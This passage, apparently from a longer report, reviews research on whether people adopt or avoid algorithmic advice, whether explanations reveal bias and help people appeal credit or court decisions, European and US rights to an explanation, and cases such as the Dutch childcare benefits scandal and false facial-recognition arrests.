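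People who saw only the model's predictions had some reason to avoid it, since they knew how large its errors were but not how large their own would be. People who saw both didn't have that reason, and across the five experiments 83% of them saw the model do better. Even in this group, people chose the model less often than those who had not seen it perform. Four experiments allowed this comparison, and in one of them the difference could have been due to chance.

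High expectations explain part of the disappointment. In another experiment, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 ranks exactly right and themselves to get 16.7. The actual numbers were 6.0 and 2.2, so they overestimated both, themselves by a larger factor. Yet seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person perform lowered confidence in the person in only one.

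Participants also became more confident in their own predictions and chose the model less often when they could earn money by coming within 20 percentiles of the right answer instead of within 5. A loan officer who finds most applications easy might likewise see little need for a classifier, even if it would help with the hard ones.

### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. They asked 288 people to predict students' results on a mathematics test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions,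 73% did.

A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted adjustment to each prediction | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though a change of 2 can do little to correct a prediction that misses by 17.5 on average. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately as a group, because more of them used the model.

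In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use predictions they could modify when the predictions came from another amateur rather than an algorithm. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be a dislike of committing to any imperfect source without a say in the result.

A bank could exploit this finding without helping anyone. If officers could adjust a risk score by up to 0.02, they might accept the classifier more readily, but they could only lower the German applicant's score from 0.70 to 0.68, still far above the threshold of 0.25. The officers would appear to share responsibility for a refusal they could not prevent.

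### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating something from an image and forecasting the popularity of songs.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the model make mistakes also chose it. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did. When Dietvorst and colleagues replaced participants' own predictions with another person's, participants were more willing to bet on the model, though seeing it make mistakes still made them less willing.

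Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. This matters for banks and hospitals, where most of the people who must adopt a system are experienced and would otherwise use their own judgment. An experiment on the general public could easily overestimate how readily they would adopt it.

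People also differ within the same experiment. *In Praise of Computation* reports that when people chose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings, they split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not respond to the information.

### Three attempts to pool the evidence

By 2025, researchers had run enough experiments for three large syntheses. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of whether people prefer AI or humans for a task. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled consumers' thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards AI. Li and colleagues pooled attitudes towards AI and decisions to use it, including only studies that compared AI with a human and appeared in well-ranked outlets.

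All three express results in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning that people favour the human.

| | Qin and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 442 | 440 | 287 |
| Studies | 163 | 172 | 136 |
| Participants | 82,078 | 76,142 | 119,358 |
| Average result | +0.27 or −0.50, depending on the task | −0.21 | −0.15 |

An average of −0.21 is a mild preference for humans. If one randomly chosen person rates an AI and another rates a human doing the same job, the AI gets the better rating about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. Results also vary so much that, under Zehnle and colleagues' model, a new experiment's result would be expected to fall anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78.

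Qin and colleagues tried to explain the variation by two features of the task: whether people see AI as more capable than humans at it, and whether they think it calls for personal treatment. Their supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, gives the average for each combination after removing eight outliers:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
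| AI seen as more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People favoured AI only when it seemed more capable and the task seemed impersonal. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of an impersonal task, and therapy and job interviews as examples of personal ones. By this account, a more accurate system will not persuade people who want someone to consider their particular circumstances. The −0.43 figure is the least certain because it comes from only 27 effect sizes.

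The ratings of capability and personal treatment came from coders, not from the participants in the original studies, so they describe how a task looks to outsiders. People in different positions may see it differently. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal while applicants see it as very personal. A bank and its borrowers could disagree about credit scoring in the same way, and the bank, not the borrowers, decides whether to adopt AI.

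Zehnle and colleagues sorted their results by domain and date. *Descriptive Statistics*, an online supplement to their paper, lists averages of −0.12 in operations and management, −0.19 in healthcare, −0.26 in investing and finance, −0.40 in social welfare and −0.45 in law and public safety. Aversion was much weaker in studies from 2020 onwards (−0.12) than in those from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42). In the recent studies, people's judgments of AI's competence were about neutral (0.02), but their feelings about it (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) were still negative.

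Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year, after adjusting for other differences between studies. But the newest articles in Zehnle and colleagues' data date from 2023, so the trend is weak evidence of how people respond to current systems, which are far more capable.

### Where the syntheses disagree

The findings contradict each other most clearly on robots. Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, at −0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms. Their figure for robots comes from only 13 effect sizes, so it may reflect the particular robots in those studies.

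They also differ on whether people act on their attitudes. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in what people said than in what they did. Li and colleagues found almost no difference in the raw averages, but after they adjusted for the features of each study, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, studies that measured behaviour were slightly less negative than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. Estimates of demand for a system based on attitudes alone are therefore likely to contain some error, and its direction is uncertain.

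Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in their supplement offer little support for this. On average, aversion was weaker when participants had money at stake (−0.16) than when they did not (−0.22), but stronger in field settings (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant.

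The evidence on control is more consistent. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people were close to neutral about AI with limited autonomy (−0.05) and more negative about AI that acted largely on its own (−0.28). Li and colleagues estimated that acceptance was 0.34 lower for AI that carries out a task than for AI that only advises. Both results fit Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people will use an imperfect model if they keep some control. They suggest that a bank would meet less resistance to a classifier that advises officers than to one that refuses applicants by itself, even if the two were equally accurate.

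Perceived capability had the largest estimated effect in Li and colleagues' analysis, at 0.48. Knowing what data an AI uses went with slightly higher acceptance (0.14, just short of statistical significance). The estimate for knowing how it works was negative (−0.26), but it came from only seven effect sizes. Zehnle and colleagues found almost the same average effect size with an explanation (−0.22) as without one (−0.21), but only 13 of their 440 effect sizes involved an explanation. So there is no good evidence that explanations increase adoption, but there is too little data to rule it out.

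### What people do at work

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices or short experiments. Only 7 of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes, and 21 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440, come from real settings. So the syntheses cannot show whether hospital staff will still respond to a warning system after a year, or how many stock recommendations a retailer's managers will override.

Older surveys suggest that many professionals did not use statistical tools. Dietvorst and colleagues cite one by Vrieze and Grove (2009) in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms for clinical predictions. They also cite one by Sanders and Manrodt (2003) in which many of 240 firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer or smaller errors. The second survey doesn't show how much the tools helped, because better-run firms may be more likely to buy forecasting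 tools and may also forecast better for other reasons.

Records of individual decisions are more informative, but they don't always show adoption. The MIT Solve evaluators described earlier were doing real work, but the experiment determined who saw the AI's advice, so it measured reliance on a system someone else had adopted.

The trial in Pakistan let doctors choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% consulted it. Their training in language models probably made them keener to use it than most doctors, or at least more comfortable with it, and the trial covered only a single session. Continued use would be a stronger test, because doctors would have seen some of the system's mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that people stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes.

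### Whether use depends on trust

Zehnle and colleagues note that billions of people use AI every day, yet research keeps finding that people resist it. This apparent contradiction arises partly because the experiments measure whether people favour AI over a human, and in about 80% of Zehnle and colleagues' data that human was an expert. When the human was not an expert, the average was 0.01, so people were indifferent. Someone who would prefer a financial adviser to a chatbot may still ask the chatbot, because the adviser costs money and is not always available. The growth in use does not show that this person has come to trust AI more than an adviser.

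In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2016 experiments, letting people adjust the model raised the share who chose to use it from 32% to 76%. Yet there were no notable differences between people who could adjust the model and those who couldn't in their confidence in it or their estimates of its accuracy.

Their 2015 experiments show that people's confidence in a model can also overstate their use of it. After seeing the model perform, participants were about as confident in its predictions as in the human's. From a survey of confidence alone, one would have expected a roughly even split, but most participants still chose the human. Seeing the model err made them less willing to choose it, by more than their stated confidence could explain.

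One reason for caution about surveys that find a correlation between trust in AI and the intention to use it is that using a system can also produce trust. If officers who trust a classifier say they plan to use it, their trust may have produced the intention, or their experience of using it may have produced the trust. In the third of the 2016 experiments, researchers assigned 818 participants to different ways of using the model for the first round. Those who could adjust its predictions were more satisfied afterwards, thought better of the model relative to themselves, and were more likely to choose it again. A survey taken then would have found that people who trusted the model intended to use it, even though the chance to adjust it had come first.

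A third factor may also influence both answers. An officer who finds the classifier useful may report trusting it and wanting to use it, even if changing the officer's trust alone would not affect the wish to use it. People usually give both answers in the same questionnaire, so a general liking for technology or a habit of choosing high ratings can also make the answers correlate.

Intentions also have little effect on use when the employer decides. Whatever officers said they would do, they will use the classifier if the bank makes it compulsory and stop if the bank cancels the contract. To find out whether trust affects use, the bank would have to let officers choose whether to use the classifier, introduce a change likely to affect trust at only some branches, and record who is still using the classifier months later.

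## Whether explanations expose bias and help people appeal

An explanation that doesn't improve a loan officer's accuracy could still be valuable if it reveals that the classifier is unfair to some applicants, or if it helps an applicant appeal against a refusal. But the officer has to notice the bias and act on it, and the applicant has to recognise that something in the decision can be challenged.

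### Direct and indirect bias

A classifier has direct bias if it uses a protected trait, such as sex or race, to score people. It has indirect bias if it uses a stand-in that correlates with the trait, such as postcode for race. The German classifier did not use sex, age or foreign-worker status, so it had no direct bias on those traits, but another input could still have acted as a stand-in for one of them.

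Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations reveal both direct bias and bias through a proxy. They took real loan records from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower a sex, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. Then they trained classifiers that were unfair to women. Some used the borrower's sex, and others instead used an invented university, which for some borrowers was a women's college.

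The 350 participants, recruited online, each saw ten applicants with a classifier's predictions and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. About 60% of participants also saw feature attributions. In every set of ten, the classifier predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the two rates:

parity = share of women accepted ÷ share of men accepted = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

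A parity of 1 means equal acceptance rates. The researchers used a benchmark from US anti-discrimination law and treated anything below 0.8 as a failure. There were so few applicants that a participant who accepted one more woman than the classifier did would reach a parity of 1.

After judging the first ten applicants, all participants learned that the classifier had failed the 0.8 benchmark. Some participants whose classifier used universities also learned which universities had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

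| What people received | Classifier used sex | Classifier used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Noticed unfairness more, but parity fell | No clear change in noticing, and parity fell |
| Warning about bias only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Warning, plus the link between universities and sex | Not tested | Noticed unfairness more, but no clear change in parity |
| Warnings and explanations together | Accepted more women, but no clear change in parity | Noticed unfairness more, and parity rose |

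Explanations alone made direct bias easier to notice, but participants who saw them accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the unfair predictions. The question may also have mattered, because participants were predicting who would repay, not deciding who should get a loan. Women did repay less often in the invented data, so someone could consider the classifier unfair and still think its predictions were good. This is probably also why explanations raised accuracy for both kinds of bias.

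The warning included an instruction to accept women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, so parity may have risen afterwards partly because decision-makers followed it. But the instruction made no clear difference to people who saw no explanations, perhaps because they couldn't tell which predictions to change.

### Loan officers who prefer not to know

Nobody's loan depended on the answers in that experiment, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Both borrowers in each pair were unemployed, and an AI rated one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. The 2,512 participants could follow the AI's recommendation or override it and approve both loans (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). According to the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*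 (Chan, 2025), participants had to show they understood that their answers would decide the outcome for two real borrowers if their response was randomly selected.

Some explanations revealed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk label. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that these explanations made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally, a relative increase of 40.6%. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three in four participants still followed the AI.

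Chan's participants became more willing to override a biased AI, while Goyal and colleagues' participants became less willing to accept women. Chan asked who should receive a loan, so participants could consider fairness even if the forecast was sound. Overriding the AI was also morally easier because they could approve both loans without hurting the low-risk borrower. A bank officer with a fixed budget might have to refuse someone else.

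In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, many participants could choose whether to see an explanation. Roughly 80% chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The second group looked at the scores more often but was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

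The difference almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender in the borrowers' profiles with arbitrary details, and it shrank when Chan offered an explanation covering only financial reasons. Chan therefore attributes the difference to wilful ignorance. Someone who hasn't seen that race raised a borrower's risk score can take the more profitable option without having to think of it as discrimination. But many people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, so much of the avoidance probably had other causes, such as lack of interest.

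When other participants could reduce the pay of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed penalties 51% higher if that person had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had played a part. Under the registered plan, however, participants paid only a cent for each dollar they took away, so the penalties are evidence of disapproval more than of a willingness to pay for fairness.

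A second experiment found another reason people might neglect explanations. An AI labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The explanation was now more useful, because a label based on the gap would deserve less weight. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after Chan guided them through the reasoning. A loan officer who knows something about an applicant that the classifier doesn't may also fail to see why the classifier's reasons matter.

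Chan's bonuses were tiny. Bank officers may gain much more from repayment, but they also have to consider discrimination law and their employer's auditors, so it is hard to say whether they would avoid explanations more or less often. A bank could reduce the problem by giving the job of finding bias to someone whose pay doesn't depend on repayment. That person could also compare acceptance rates across thousands of applicants, which would reveal a disparity that the explanation of one refusal might not show. Even an officer who reads every explanation may miss a bias, because an explanation can omit the factor that drove the result. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also warns that explanations detached from a model may misrepresent it.

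### What a refused applicant can use

Applicants see only their own decision, but they know their circumstances better than the officer does and have more reason to look for a mistake. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular with users except after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. But a counterfactual mostly helps with the next application. Learning that the bank would have approved an 18-month loan gives the German applicant no reason to think the refusal of a 48-month loan was wrong.

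Applicants who want to appeal a credit decision need grounds, such as evidence that the bank recorded the wrong account balance or that the classifier used information it should have ignored. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that explanations limited to technical details don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on, and cites evidence that people who see LIME or SHAP explanations are unsure how to interpret them.

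In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that explanations should include the norms and values behind a system's use. A bank might have to explain why it set the threshold at 0.25 or why it considers the length of a loan relevant. The applicant could then object to the policy even if the classifier had applied it correctly.

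Applicants may also receive a different explanation from the one the system produced. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article drawing on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, reports that employees rarely pass AI outputs on to customers, managers or colleagues unchanged. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal may therefore need the written record as well as the officer's account.

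### Fewer appeals, for better or worse

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation.

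Both kinds of explanation raised trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, the average participant was still slightly inclined to appeal.

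People may have been less inclined to appeal because they understood the ruling better. Appeals take time and money, and someone who realises that theirs is hopeless is better off dropping it. People may also appeal unexplained decisions because they wrongly assume that the AI is careless. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The difference seemed to come largely from beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judges were, and it shrank when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or the parties had a hearing. If some of those beliefs are mistaken, correcting them could prevent pointless appeals.

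The Dublin results are also consistent with the possibility that explanations discourage people from challenging wrong rulings. Learning how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point reduction from learning how it had reached its recommendation. Yet a general description of an AI does little to help people judge whether it made a mistake in their own case. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, but a court can be just as respectful when it explains a wrong ruling. These percentages don't establish what caused the trust, because the researchers couldn't control who felt respected.

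In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. By that standard, a fall in appeals is not a success in itself, because the explanation may have weakened people's ability to contest decisions when it was supposed to support it.

The experiment can't tell these possibilities apart because it measured intentions after an imagined defeat, without comparing correct and incorrect rulings. Suppose that out of 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 are wrong. In this invented example, explanations reduce the number of appeals from 500 to 350, but they could do so in very different ways:

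| | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Explanations help people recognise wrong rulings | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| Explanations make people accept any ruling | 315 | 35 | 350 |

To test whether explanations help people appeal wrong rulings, researchers could give participants a case file and a ruling, correct for some and wrong for others, and randomly choose who also sees an explanation. The wrong rulings and their explanations should come from real AI errors, because if researchers reversed a correct ruling instead, its explanation would contradict it. Participants should have to give something up to appeal, and an appeal should earn a reward only if the ruling was wrong.

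Another group should receive a polite but uninformative explanation, like the "placebic" explanations in Eiband and colleagues' meal experiment. If that group's appeals fell as much as everyone else's, courtesy would be the likely cause.

A court could run a similar test on real cases by adding explanations to a random selection of its letters. Independent judges would have to review a random sample of all rulings, including those nobody appealed, because counting only successful appeals would miss the people whom an explanation had persuaded to accept a wrong ruling.

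### Legal rights to an explanation

People who are refused a loan often have a legal right to an explanation. The conditions differ between laws, and some apply only if the classifier played a large enough part in the decision. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an article by SmarterArticles, describes the three European rights listed in the table.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | In application |
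|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without AI | Specific, accurate reasons | Yes |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Yes |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, human intervention, a chance to comment and a review | From 20 November 2026 |
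| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with legal or similarly significant adverse effects | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally from 2 August 2026 |

American lenders give their reasons for denying credit in an adverse action notice. Datta points out in *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?* that these reasons can teach people how to repair their credit, but that AI has made them much harder to obtain. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and accurate, and the AI company Multimodal notes that lenders have the same obligations whatever kind of model they use.

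A lender with a random forest therefore has to turn its calculations into a short list of reasons. If it used SHAP, the German applicant's notice might list the length of the loan and the low checking balance. But SHAP and LIME can rank the same inputs differently, so two lenders with identical classifiers could give different reasons for the same refusal. Both lists would be specific, and it would be hard to tell which was more accurate.

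### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows them if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds the right to information about the logic behind such decisions.

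The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap. If a credit agency calculated a score and a bank then refused the loan, the agency could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the bank that one of its officers had made the decision. The applicant might then have no right to an explanation of the score from either.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it so strongly that it plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. This can apply even when an officer signs the refusal.

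The applicant's rights can therefore depend on how much the bank's officers rely on the score. Suppose officers at one bank refuse nearly everyone with a bad score, while officers at another study each file and often disagree with the score. The same score from the same agency could count as an automated decision at the first bank and as one piece of evidence at the second.

An agreement rate can't show which of these is happening. A bank could provide better evidence by having officers record a judgment on some applications before they see the score, then checking how often they abandon that judgment afterwards. The bank's rules also matter, since officers have less freedom to disagree with the score if they need a supervisor's permission. Both would be useful to a court, although the SCHUFA ruling doesn't prescribe a particular measure.

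This question matters less for borrowers under the Consumer Credit Directive. An applicant can ask for an explanation and a review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer gave the score little weight.

### What a company has to explain

A second ruling, in February 2025, clarified what an explanation under the GDPR must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment.

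The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because few people could understand either. The explanation must also enable the customer to challenge the decision.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. But a counterfactual alone may not meet the Court's test, because an applicant who learns that a higher income would have brought approval can't check whether the company had the right income on file unless they also see the recorded figure.

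Companies can't withhold the information just by calling it a trade secret. They must give the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling does less to help when a system is hard to understand because it is complex.

### Human oversight and the AI Act's dates

The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow human oversight, and Article 86 gives people affected by these systems a right to an explanation. For example, a loan applicant can ask the bank what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so in credit cases it will often matter less than the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

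The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Eduverse's copy of the amended article, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and lists the exceptions. Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so it formally applies already. But the section that defines which systems are high-risk has been postponed, and until it applies, it is unclear whether an applicant could successfully use Article 86.

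The postponed sections apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the date for AI built into certain regulated products as 2 August 2028.

Article 14, on human oversight, is in the postponed sections. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and disregard or reverse it when necessary. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions explicitly.

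Awareness may not be enough, since even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial made more mistakes when they received faulty advice. Even if a bank gives its officers an explanation for every score, those with repayment bonuses may seldom open it. To test its oversight, the bank could plant known errors among the applications, as Yin and colleagues suggest, and count how many its officers catch. To test for bias, it could plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or in a stand-in for sex such as the university attended, and compare the decisions.

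## What happened when institutions acted on opaque scores

Public agencies, police forces, courts and hospitals have acted on classifiers' output for years, and official inquiries, court records and studies describe some of the results. When an institution looks for something rare, such as benefit fraud, a classifier that seldom makes mistakes may still flag mostly innocent people.

### Why most fraud flags are wrong

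Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 benefit claims, of which 0.5% are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest claims | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| All claims | 23,900 | 976,100 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only 2% of honest claims, but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1, so about five in six of its flags are wrong (19,900 of 23,900). For half its flags to be right, it would have to catch as much fraud while flagging only 0.4% of honest claims.

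The flags are still useful for deciding which files to open first. A random claim has a 1 in 200 chance of being fraudulent and a flagged claim about 1 in 6, so investigators who start with the flagged claims find about 33 times as much fraud per file. But if the agency treats a flag as proof and stops payment, it cuts off 19,900 honest people along with 4,000 fraudsters. How much a staff review reduces the damage depends on how accurate the review is. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, they accuse 3,600 fraudsters and 1,990 honest people, so more than a third of the accusations are still false.

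Harm can come from the model's errors, from opacity that hides them, from staff who defer to the flag, or from the rule that determines what happens to a flagged person. We can't divide the harm in the four cases below exactly among these causes, but we can ask how much would have remained if one of them had been different.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any excess. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a model to find applications likely to contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on official inquiries, the model compared each application with past ones that the authorities had classed as correct or incorrect, and scored it on several dozen risk factors. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The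 authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official without any information about why they had scored high.

Parents' payments were suspended as soon as the model selected them. Officials then asked for more evidence, but parents who tried to find out what was missing often got no answer. The authorities could reclaim everything if a signature was missing or if parents had paid their own share of the costs late.

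This rule hit poorer families hardest. The scheme covered up to 96% of costs for a low-income family and 33.3% for a high-income one. If both spent €12,000 on childcare and forgot the same signature, the first would owe up to €11,520 and the second about €4,000. If an official had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, the authorities automatically treated any debt above €3,000 as the result of deliberate intent or gross negligence, and no longer let them repay in instalments. The authorities used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster, although it was not evidence of anyone's intentions.

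Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the Dutch benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In July 2020 the country's Data Protection Authority reported on the use of nationality data, and that December a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose analysis Equinet published, then examined the records of everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 or 2018. For each procedure, it divided the odds of a bad outcome for people of foreign descent by the odds for people of Dutch descent, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

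| Procedure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a "high allowance, high risk" rule | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation by CAF, a separate anti-fraud programme | 16.10 | Programme cancelled |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

If the two groups had been the same size, a ratio of 8.39 would mean that about 89 of every 100 people the model selected were of foreign descent. These ratios don't adjust for income or family size, and they don't show how many people in each group had made a mistake. The most unequal procedure was officials' own searches by nationality, so abolishing the model would not have ended the discrimination. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

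The repayment rule probably did the most damage, because even a model that flagged only real mistakes could have ruined families over a signature. The model helped determine which families faced the rule, and escaping it was harder because neither the parents nor the official could see what had raised the score. How much officials deferred to the score is harder to judge. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their new fraud detection methods, so officials had a reason to pursue families whether or not they believed the score.

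Welfare recipients flagged by Rotterdam's risk score could face similarly harsh consequences. Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the city's model, found that small errors by flagged recipients had led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and even the loss of all benefits. Amsterdam was more cautious with a later welfare model. Caseworkers judged whether applications deserved investigation, including those the model had not flagged, and Lighthouse Reports obtained the results by nationality, gender and other traits. The city dropped the model after a disappointing pilot, before using it for routine decisions.

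The government is still compensating victims of the childcare scandal. According to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (2026), about 70,000 people had applied by October 2026, the government had recognised 44,000 as victims, and the budget was approaching €12 billion. These figures cover the whole scandal, not only the families the model selected. Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge, had warned about the injustice as a government lawyer. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling most claims for further damages was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. Investigators are looking into sensitive files that the finance ministry had not shared with a parliamentary inquiry.

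### Arrests after false face matches

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a suspect into a numerical template, compares it with stored templates and returns the most similar faces. Each face gets a similarity score, which is easy to mistake for a probability, but a score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person. If the culprit isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else.

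Large databases are likely to contain lookalikes. One system available to Florida police held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one image in a million resembled the suspect closely enough to score 93% by chance, a search would return about 38 wrong images.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against Florida police, describes how a face recognition match led to the arrest of Robert Dillon. It gives only Dillon's side, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant at another agency ran a face search, apparently using those photographs. The sergeant reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

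The lead investigator called Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Another officer later showed the restaurant's manager six photographs. The manager knew the man as a regular customer but had not watched him approach the girl. The manager picked Dillon and was "100%" sure.

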